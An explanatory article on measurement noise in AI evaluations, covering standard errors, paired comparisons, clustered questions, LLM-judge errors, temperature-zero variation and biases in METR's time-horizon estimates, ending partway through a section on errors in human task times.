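# Measurement noise in AI evaluations and the feedback from decisions based on past results

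## How an evaluation score becomes a decision

In an AI evaluation, someone runs an AI system on a set of tasks, marks the results and reports a score, usually the share of tasks the system got right or the share on which it failed in some specified way. Other people then use the score to make decisions. For example, a developer releases the higher-scoring of two candidate models, a hospital buys one transcription tool over another, and a safety team holds back a model because it did too well on a test of hacking skill. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) lists model deployment, safety standards, research conclusions and labour-market forecasts among the things that evaluations of language models now drive.

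An evaluation score is only an estimate. Any test leaves out many tasks similar to the ones it includes, and a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so an equally good second test would usually give a somewhat different score. Decisions based on scores can go wrong in two ways, which people often confuse. A decision-maker can mistake a lucky score for evidence of a good system. Or the score may be accurate, but the decision based on it changes the system, so the score no longer describes it.

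### What a score estimates

An estimate can only be wrong relative to some true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that the test questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The *true score*, which nobody can observe, is the average the system would get over that whole population with unlimited repeats of every question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test.

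Sometimes only the particular questions in a test matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where a learner only needs to know those answers. Most AI evaluations are meant to measure something broader. For example, a buyer uses a model's score on a hundred programming puzzles to judge how well it programs in general. This difference affects decisions because, as NIST's *New Report* points out, two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions even when the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ on similar questions in general.

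The usual measure of an estimate's precision is its *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the average of many estimates made in the same way. Wang calculates the standard error for a model that gets half the questions right on HumanEval, a Python programming test with 164 questions. Each answer is marked 1 or 0, so at 50% correct the standard deviation of a single mark (its typical distance from the average) is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. Averaging 164 independent marks divides this by √164, about 12.8, which gives a standard error of 0.039, or about 4 percentage points. In general, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions.

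Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives the conventional 95% range, in this case from about 42% to 58%. That is a lot of room for a score that a results table would print as "50%". Precision is also expensive: since the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it to 2 points takes four times as many questions, 656 of them. Comparing two models is harder still if each takes its own separate test, because both scores carry error. The standard error of the difference is then 4 × √2, close to 6 points, and the gap has to reach about 11 points before it passes the usual test of significance. (Giving both models the same questions helps, often considerably.)

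Miller uses a made-up example to show how accounting for measurement error can change which model someone picks. Two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, are being considered for a job that involves coding and mathematics. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, which consists of school mathematics questions in many languages. Dreadnought therefore has the higher score on two of the three tests, and by wider margins. But once Miller computes the errors, only the MATH gap can be distinguished from chance, so the limited evidence favours Galleon. HumanEval has too few questions to make its gap reliable, and MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 questions in translation, so they carry less independent information than their number suggests.

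### Noise shrinks with more questions and bias does not

Suppose a computer program marks the answers and accepts some wrong ones, so that a model with a true score of 50% scores 53% on average. The extra 3 points are a *bias*, an error that stays the same size however many questions or repeats the evaluator adds. *Variance*, the square of the standard error, measures the scatter around 53% and shrinks with more questions.

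The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. With 164 questions, that is about 15 + 9 = 24 (in squared points), so the typical total error is 4.9 points. Using a hundred times as many questions (16,400) removes almost all the variance but leaves the bias unchanged, so the total error falls by less than 2 points, to 3.0.

The larger test creates false confidence, because the 95% range narrows around a biased score. At 164 questions the range is wide enough to contain the true score of 50% about 88 times in 100. At 1,640 questions it does so about 32 times in 100, and at 16,400 practically never. Messing reports the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models. The conventional ranges contained the right value less often as more data went in. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, warns that if an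 AI model does the marking and treats the old and new versions of a product differently, adding tasks only makes the wrong answer more precise.

Miller's assumption of random sampling can also hide a bias. Test developers write questions or gather them from convenient sources, rather than sampling them from an infinite population. If the resulting questions are easier on average than the wider class of tasks, every score overstates performance on that class, and the standard error does not reflect this bias.

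The term "true score" comes from psychological testing, where it has a slightly different meaning. *Reliability* (Revelle and Condon, 2014) defines it as the expected score over an infinite number of repeats of the measurement, including any systematic bias. By that definition, the lenient marking program has raised the model's true score to 53%. For decisions about AI systems, it is more useful to separate the true score from bias. The true score then assumes correct marking and the right mix of tasks, and the 3 points count as bias. Whether a bias matters depends on the decision. If the program adds the same 3 points to every model, their ranking stays the same, but the extra points can change whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark.

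### How to read a surprisingly good result

Error also changes how one should read a score that stands out. Suppose a team evaluates many small changes to a product. The true effects of the changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the evaluation adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. If one change scores 3 points above the average, how far above average is its true effect likely to be?

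A change that measures 3 points above average probably has a true effect less than 3 points above average. Its true effect could be exactly 3, or it could be 2 with noise raising the score, or 4 with noise lowering it. True effects cluster around the average, so more changes have a true effect of 2 than of 4, and noise is more likely to have raised the score than lowered it.

The size of the correction depends on the variances of the true differences and the noise. The true differences have a variance of 2² = 4 and the noise has a variance of 1² = 1, so the measured scores have a variance of 5. The share of that variance due to true differences, called the *reliability ratio*, is 4/5 = 0.8. Schultzberg uses these figures in an example about changes to an AI support agent. The best guess at a true value is the group average plus the ratio times the measured distance from that average. For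 the change that measured +3, this gives 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

The same result deserves a very different reading when the test is noisier:

| Standard deviation of true differences | Standard deviation of noise | Reliability ratio | Best guess for a result of +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 point | 0.8 | +2.4 |
| 2 points | 2 points | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 points | 4 points | 0.2 | +0.6 |

The last row assumes the noise of a 164-question test at 50% correct, with a separate draw of questions for each change. On average, four-fifths of an apparent 3-point advantage would be luck. The table also shows that reliability depends on both the test and the group of candidates. A test that separates a weak model from a strong one well may be nearly useless for ranking twelve versions of the same model, because the noise is just as large but the true differences are tiny.

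Candidates chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when tested again, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Revelle and Condon illustrate it with trainee pilots whose flight scores average 50 and have a reliability of 0.5. A trainee who scores 70 on one flight has an estimated true score of 60, and one who scores 30 has an estimated true score of 40. An instructor who praises the first and shouts at the second will tend to see the first get worse and the second improve, even though neither pilot's skill has changed, and may well conclude that shouting works. Similarly, a team that finds a model with an unusually bad safety score and applies a patch that does nothing will tend to see a better score on the next test and may report it as progress.

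There are two good objections to correcting scores in this way. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, points out that the corrected score is biased for the individual. If a change's true effect is 3 points above average, its raw score averages 3 over many repeats, but its corrected score averages only 2.4, even though the correction is right on average across all the changes that measured 3. Brennan also observes that the corrected score depends on the comparison group. Suppose a model scores 65 on a test with a reliability of 0.8. If the average of all models is 50, the best guess is 62. If the evaluator compares it only with models from the same developer, whose average is 60, and the reliability is the same, the best guess becomes 64, and the score gives no basis for choosing between the two groups.

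The argument for the correction, which *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* also makes, is that it uses what the evaluator already knew about the spread of true scores. It also improves accuracy. In the example with a ratio of 0.8, the typical error is 1 point for the raw score and √(4 × 1/5), or about 0.9, for the corrected score. That gain is small, but it is much larger when noise dominates. For someone who has to make many similar decisions and cares about the overall record, accuracy seems to matter more than Brennan's point about groups. That point is hard to answer for a single high-stakes system with no obvious comparison group. The straight-line formula also doesn't correct bias, and it is exact only under certain assumptions, usually that true differences and noise both follow a bell curve.

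When all candidates belong to one group and their scores are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change their ranking, because it pulls every score towards the same average by the same proportion. A team that only wants the best of ten candidates would choose the same one with or without it. The correction matters when the team needs to know how much better that candidate is, for instance to decide whether the gain justifies a higher running cost.

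### Three routes from an old estimate to a new decision

The simplest way to turn a score into a decision is to compare it with a limit or with rivals' scores. Suppose an online shop will launch a shopping assistant only if it invents product details in at most 5% of its replies. The assistant does so in 8 of 200 test replies, or 4%, and the shop launches it. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 5%. An assistant with a true rate of 6% would pass this test about one time in three. Choosing the top scorer among rivals adds an upward bias to the winner's score, known as the winner's curse.

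An estimate can also become the baseline for later comparisons. Suppose a team maintains the written instructions for an AI tool that summarises meetings. The current version has a true score of 71 but got 74 by luck, and the team recorded 74 as the score to beat. A colleague then writes a version with a true score of 73, which measures exactly 73. The team rejects it because it looks 1 point worse, although it is actually 2 points better. Every later proposal will face the same 3-point handicap for as long as the old score stands. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) study AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. They call the version in place the incumbent and observe that its lucky error is subtracted from every later measured gain. Scoring the incumbent again on fresh questions would remove the handicap, but it would require another evaluation.

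In the remaining route, people read the estimate and change the system it measured. Suppose an evaluation finds that a bank's support bot gives wrong answers to 12% of questions about refunds, and this is exactly right. The engineers update the bot with new training examples about refunds, and the error rate falls to 5%. The 12% figure is now out of date because people acted on it, not because of noise. This property of some estimates is called performativity. Customers can also cause such a change. If they hear that the bot is bad at refunds and take difficult cases to the telephone line, the bot receives easier questions and its average improves even though nobody has edited it.

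In the shop and in the summarising team, each system's true score stays the same. The assistant invents details at the same rate whether or not it passes, and the old instructions have a true score of 71 before and after the team records 74. The estimate can lead people to launch or keep the wrong system, but it does not change how good that system is. At the bank, the true score of the bot that customers use has changed. More questions, fresh questions and a correction for reliability all help correct a wrong estimate of a fixed true score, but after the system has changed, somebody has to measure it again.

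Both effects can appear in a single before-and-after comparison, which is largely why people confuse them. Suppose the engineers had looked at error rates for twenty topics and chosen refunds because its measured rate, 12%, was the worst. The true rate was 10%, and the other 2 points were bad luck. Retraining lowers the true rate to 7%, and the next evaluation measures 7%. The team records an improvement of 5 points, of which the training produced 3. If the team had retested the old bot on fresh questions before retraining it, the measured error rate would have been 10% on average.

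## Where the noise in a score comes from

A model that gets half the questions right on a 164-question test has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Part of that error comes from the choice of questions, and the rest comes from the model giving different answers to the same question on different attempts. Adding questions reduces both parts, but repeating the same questions reduces only the second. The marking, the wording of the instructions and the computer running the test can also add errors, some of which the usual standard error doesn't include.

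### Data noise and prediction noise

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 10% chance on each hard one, its true score is 50%.

These chances lie 0.4 above or below their average of 0.5, so their variance, called the *data variance*, is 0.4² = 0.16. Because of it, a test with a few more easy questions would have given a higher score. The model's mark on a single question also varies. A mark that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has a variance of q(1 − q), which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both easy and hard questions. The average of these variances, here 0.09, is the *prediction variance*. The data and prediction variances add up to 0.25, which matches the formula p(1 − p) for a model that is right half the time.

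Wang states the general rule for a model A, a question x and the random element ε in the model's answers, with E standing for an average:

Var[A] = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A])

The first term on the right-hand side is the data variance, and the second is the prediction variance. The sum is exact because the difference between a mark and the overall average equals the difference between the mark and the model's average on that question, plus the difference between that question's average and the overall average. Squaring this sum also produces a product of the two parts, but the product averages to zero because the differences between the marks and the question's average cancel out on each question.

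If the evaluator asks N questions and lets the model try each one K times, the variance of the final score is (data variance + prediction variance / K) / N. Extra attempts therefore shrink the prediction noise and leave the data noise alone. For the easy-and-hard example with 164 questions, the errors in percentage points are:

| Attempts per question | Standard error for these 164 questions | Standard error for all similar questions |
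|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 3.1 |

Many evaluators run a test several times and report how much the score moved between runs. This measures only prediction noise, the middle column of the table, because every run uses the same questions. In Wang's example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer. Rerunning the test would show B ahead by 2 every time. But on a fresh set of 100 questions, A's score would typically move by about 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that B is better. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents on fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for calculating confidence ranges from prediction noise alone.

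Comparing whole runs is also a poor way to measure prediction noise. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance between the five total scores was a very unstable estimate of that noise. An estimate calculated from the marks on each question in the same runs had about 500 times less variance.

How much repeated attempts reduce a score's variance depends on how the model's chance of answering correctly varies across questions. In an example by Miller, these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one attempt per question, two cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

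The table's two error columns correspond to two quantities that Keller and colleagues distinguish in their report for NIST: benchmark accuracy, for the fixed questions, and generalized accuracy, for the wider population. An evaluator has to choose between them before calculating an error. With 100 attempts per question, the same data would give a benchmark accuracy of 50%, give or take 0.2, and a generalized accuracy of 50%, give or take 3.1. The smaller error is the right one only when the fixed questions are all that matter, as in a driving theory test with public questions.

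Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw and estimates the spread of difficulties together with each AI model's ability. It also estimates the difficulty of every question and breaks down the variance. According to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, the analysis covered 22 models on three tests: graduate-level science questions, hard reasoning tasks and multilingual general knowledge. A drawback of the method is that, unlike a simple average, it relies on an assumption about the shape of the difficulty distribution.

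### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can subtract one model's mark from the other's on each question and then average the differences. This is a *paired comparison*. The variance of each difference is:

Var[A − B] = Var[A] + Var[B] − 2Cov[A, B]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. If the two models take separate tests, the covariance is zero and the variances add. On a shared test, an unusually easy set of questions raises both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared luck.

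Suppose a second model has the same 90% and 10% chances on the same questions as the first. On separate tests, the variance of the difference would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. On a shared test, the covariance is 0.16, so the variance falls to 0.50 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.18. With 164 questions, the standard error of the difference drops from 5.5 points to 3.3. The remaining 0.18 is all prediction variance, 0.09 from each model, because the data variance cancels. Averaging ten attempts per question would reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

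Real models never agree perfectly about which questions are hard, so some data noise survives. Wang gives these approximate figures for typical pairs of models that get about half of HumanEval's 164 questions right:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, one attempt | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate, averaged over many attempts | 4 points | 8 points |
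| Paired, one attempt | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many attempts | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

An evaluator who uses pairing and averaging together can detect differences roughly a third of the size or smaller without writing new questions. Both are needed because pairing alone leaves the prediction noise, and averaging alone leaves the data noise of both models.

The combination works well because, in paired comparisons, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. Wang found this pattern across many tests, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 sampled answers each, the data error in a comparison was typically less than half the prediction error. For two training runs that began from the same model, the data error on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, was about a sixth of the prediction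 error. With one answer per task, one run's lead was 1.7 standard errors, too small to pass the usual significance test. Averaging the results over five consecutive saved versions from each run raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

This finding also partly justifies judging noise by rerunning a test, since reruns capture most of the error when prediction noise dominates the comparison. But an evaluator has to measure both kinds of noise to know whether it dominates, and Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers.

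Averaging has drawbacks too. With enough attempts, an evaluator can show that a model with a 61% chance of answering each question correctly beats one with a 60% chance, even though no user would notice the difference. The average may also be the wrong measure for a product that makes several attempts and picks the best. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second has a far higher average, but the first would solve every problem given enough attempts and a reliable checker.

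### Related questions and small tests

The formulas so far assume that each question adds independent information. Reading tests often violate this assumption by asking several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so a group of related questions, called a *cluster*, provides less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

Miller's correction adds a term to the ordinary variance of the score. For each pair of questions in the same cluster, it multiplies the two marks' differences from the overall average. It then sums the products, counting each pair twice, and divides by n², where n is the number of questions. If a model tends to get whole clusters right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows, but the variance barely changes if the marks within a cluster are unrelated, because the products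 then cancel out.

Miller applied this correction to Anthropic's models on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, a factor of 3.05. Because standard error falls with the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP was about as informative as 9,622 / 3.05², or roughly 1,030, independent questions. On MGSM, with its translated questions, the factor was 1.88, so 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10. The number of questions per cluster is not enough to predict the correction, so an evaluator has to calculate it from the marks. Wang's figures don't include this correction, so they may understate the error on tests with related questions.

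Different wordings of the same question also form a cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether further training had made models more self-interested, using 30 questions with six wordings each, and treated these as 30 independent units of evidence rather than 180. Repeated answers to the same question are clustered too. In the easy-and-hard example, someone who counted ten answers to each of 164 questions as 1,640 independent marks would report a standard error of 1.2 points for the wider population of questions, when the correct figure is 3.2.

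Small tests cause a different problem. The usual 95% range assumes that the score's errors follow a bell curve and that the observed marks give a good estimate of their size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the method works for tests with thousands of questions, but that on small, specialised tests it usually makes the range far too narrow. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.)

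For example, if a model gets 30 out of 30 questions right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the 95% range includes only 100%. But a model with a true score of 90% would get a perfect result on such a test about 4% of the time. Over many 30-question tests of that model, the usual range would contain the true score about 81% of the time, not the intended 95%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, both Bayesian and conventional, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. One conventional alternative, the Wilson interval, includes every true score that would make the observed result unsurprising. For a result of 30 out of 30, it runs from 89% to 100%. For the model with a true score of 90%, it contains that score about 97 times in 100.

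Wang is less strict and considers the bell curve adequate above about 100 questions. Whether that is safe depends on the score. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% range contains a true score of 50% about 94 times in 100, close to the intended 95, but it contains a true score of 95% only about 88 times in 100. The method is therefore least reliable when a model is nearly perfect or when an evaluator is looking for a rare failure.

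### Errors in the marking

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with a key, but grading essays, advice and conversations takes judgement. Evaluators often use another language model, called an LLM judge, to grade them. Its verdicts can vary at random and can also be wrong in a consistent direction.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the random part by using two OpenAI models as judges to compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a task disagreed with the majority verdict. The disagreement was concentrated in certain tasks. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 tasks, and the highest rate was 56%.

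These figures understate how often two single verdicts would disagree. If a judge chooses one answer 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, two independent verdicts will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed an average of 11 repeats across the tasks to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-repeat verdict.

The experiment was deliberately difficult for the judges, because both answers to each task were good. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so some reversals may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. Kaplan got much steadier results by having a judge sort replies into a few defined categories, such as whether a model accepted or declined extra resources. When the judge scored 600 replies again, 98.5% of them got the same label. The judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's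 comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models under test. Random judging errors therefore seem to matter most when the judge chooses between answers of similar quality. They also tend to average out over many questions, as prediction noise does.

Errors with a consistent direction do not average out. In Schultzberg's example, the old version of a product truly succeeds on 63% of tasks and the new one on 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's successes and 5% of its failures, so it passes 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55% of the old version's answers.

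If the judge were equally accurate on the new version, it would pass 0.90 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 60.25%. The measured gain would be 1.7 points, slightly less than the true gain of 2, but the evaluation would still favour the better version. If the judge instead passed only 87% of the new version's successes, perhaps because their style was unfamiliar, the pass rate would be 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.3%. The evaluation would then show a loss of 0.25 points despite the true gain of 2, and a larger test would not correct the error.

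Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge marks a model before and after a change. In Schultzberg's example, that holds only if the judge is equally accurate on both versions, which using the same judge doesn't guarantee. One known cause of unequal accuracy is a language model judge favouring its own writing. A team can check for unequal accuracy by having people mark a sample of answers from each version and comparing their marks with the judge's.

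Surface features of a text can also push a judge's verdicts in one direction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) altered 3,822 responses about social stereotypes with typing errors, slang and missing punctuation, then compared each judge's verdicts on the original and altered texts. Judges changed from "neutral" to "biased" far more often than the reverse, by up to 120 times. At a realistic level of typing errors, the least stable of the four judges changed 10.7% of its verdicts and the most stable changed 1.2%. The experiment measured only consistency, since nobody established the right verdict for each response. Still, if a new version of a product writes more informally than the old one, such a judge could report an increase in bias that comes only from the change in style.

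### Prompts and computers

An evaluator usually uses one wording of the judge's instructions throughout a test. When Yagubyan tried a second wording with the same meaning on ten tasks, 5 of 20 majority verdicts changed. The choice of judge mattered about as much, since the two judges agreed on the preferred answer for 22 of the 29 tasks.

The usual standard error leaves out this source of variation because it uses only the differences between questions within one test. Suppose changing the wording shifts the final score with a standard deviation of 2 points. On a 164-question test, the reported standard error is 3.9 points and the full one is √(3.9² + 2²) = 4.4, so the reported error is only slightly too low. With 1,640 questions, the reported error falls to 1.2 points, but the full error is still about 2.4. With 16,400 questions, the figures are 0.4 and 2.0. This explains why conventional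 ranges can become less trustworthy as data grows, as Messing found. Spreading the questions over five wordings would help more than adding questions, because it would cut the wording error from 2 points to about 0.9.

According to Kaplan, Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the real errors 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. Messing's abstract says that the usual methods underestimate the error but does not give this figure, so the size of the underestimate is less certain than its direction. The abstract also reports that when Messing measured each source of error first and used the measurements to allocate a fixed number of model calls, the error in an estimate of accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, fell by about half.

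In tests of AI agents, the computer is another source of error. An agent may install software, run programs and try again after a failure, so its result depends on the memory, processing power and time available. If a program runs out of memory, the agent can fail a task it would otherwise have solved. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that such settings can move scores by several percentage points, sometimes by more than the gap between leading models. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises the experiment. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources, and the scores with the most and the fewest resources differed by 6 points.

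Extra resources, up to about three times the specified amount, mainly prevented failures that had little to do with the agent's ability. Beyond that, they let agents solve tasks they could not solve before. There is therefore no single correct limit that would remove the error, because a generous limit measures what an agent can do with plenty of computing power, while a strict one measures how well it works with limited resources. Developers who compare agents need to give each the same limits, which should match the conditions in which people will use the agent.

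Ordinary noise can be mistaken for an effect of the server a model runs on. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. But two samples from the same version of a model typically differed by about as much, so the servers may have added little. Separating the two effects would require repeated runs on each server.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

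A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most probable next word and so give the same answer every time. An evaluator might hope to remove the noise by setting the temperature to zero or by fixing the *random seed*, the number that determines the sequence of random choices.

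Answers still vary at temperature zero. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two sets of supporting software. Scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of at least 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points could easily be luck. In Yagubyan's tests, lowering the temperature to zero reduced the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan suggests that small rounding differences and the way servers group requests cause the remaining variation.

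Data noise remains even when a model's answers are perfectly repeatable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 prompts on five random subsets of questions, using three small open models at temperature zero, where they always chose the most probable word. With 200 general-knowledge questions in each subset, one model had a different best prompt all five times, and the changes in ranking came from the questions. The prompts near the top had similar average scores, though, so choosing the wrong one might have lowered the score only slightly.

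Temperature zero can also make the remaining noise harder to reduce. In the easy-and-hard example, the model would now get every easy question right and every hard question wrong. Its prediction variance would fall from 0.09 to zero, but its data variance would rise from 0.16 to 0.25, so a single run would still have a standard error of 3.9 points. Averaging ten attempts per question would lower this to 3.2 points at the normal temperature, but would not lower it at temperature zero, because all ten attempts would be identical. The data variance rises more in Miller's example with evenly spread chances, tripling from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, with about the same total.

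Lowering the temperature can also change the true score. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from one third to 1, for an average of 67%. At temperature zero, the model gets right exactly the questions on which its chance was above one half, and its average rises to 75%. Adding more questions would not correct this 8-point difference, because the evaluator has measured a different system.

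Fixing the seed doesn't change a model's average score over all possible seeds, but the evaluator sees the score from only one. If that seed is lucky for the model, every rerun repeats the inflated score. A small change to the model can then lead to different random choices, which is why Wang calls both a fixed seed and a low temperature brittle. A fixed seed helps engineers find software faults because it lets them reproduce a result, but several attempts with different seeds give more information about the true score. Testing at temperature zero is reasonable when the product will run at temperature zero, although the evaluator still has to account for the choice of questions.

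## How noisy inputs bias the time horizon of AI models

Random errors in a model's scores mostly average out as an evaluator adds tasks. But some evaluations combine the scores with other measurements, such as task difficulty, and random errors in those can push the final result in one direction. This happens with the *time horizon*, a measure of AI capability from the evaluation nonprofit METR. The size of the error matters because many forecasts of AI progress start from this measure.

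### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper puts the horizon of o3, an OpenAI model, at about 110 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long a model can work alone, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

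In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the test, with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a person needs, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula shows that the horizon for any success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

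Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is roughly what METR's results imply for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. Since 4^(1/0.6) is about 10, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. With a steeper slope of 1, the 50% horizon would still be 12 hours but the 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

METR chooses the h and β that make the model's successes and failures most probable. The tasks form about 80 clusters, or families, of similar tasks, like the questions about a shared reading passage. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

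METR calculates a 95% range by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its data and recalculating the horizon each time. The range often runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, and it is wider for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the data hardly show where the model's success rate would drop off.

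### How a better record can shorten the horizon

METR's fitting program used to include a penalty on β², which made the fitted curves shallower. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to stop a fit from following noise too closely, but this one introduced a bias. Most of the evidence about a strong model comes from tasks it usually solves, and a curve that matches those high success rates but falls too slowly reaches 50% at too long a task length. When METR removed the effect of the penalty in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to make the horizons of weak models too short.

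Occasional failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. If a steep curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of passing a one-minute task and the model fails, the fit gets much worse. The fit of a shallower curve that gave it 98% would worsen far less, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The changed record was strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

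METR then tried other reasonable curves. Across these curves, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about 2. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the model's results on it from the rest. The most accurate version used the same slope for every model, apparently because the noise from estimating a separate slope for each one outweighs the benefit. METR's figures imply that this version puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours, about 30% below the headline value.

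The choice of tasks can matter even more. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer might have trained a model on them. Leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks in a set called RE-Bench, which moved the result by nearly 5 hours. The previous model, Opus 4.5, never succeeded on one of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just unusually good at this kind of task, in which case the drop is mostly data noise.

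### Why errors in human times do not cancel

The curve also depends on how long each task takes a person. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length. In version 1.1, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting 8 hours or more.

METR found that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. These errors make some tasks look too long and others too short. Because long tasks are rare, regression to the mean also applies to the tasks, and most of those with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they look.

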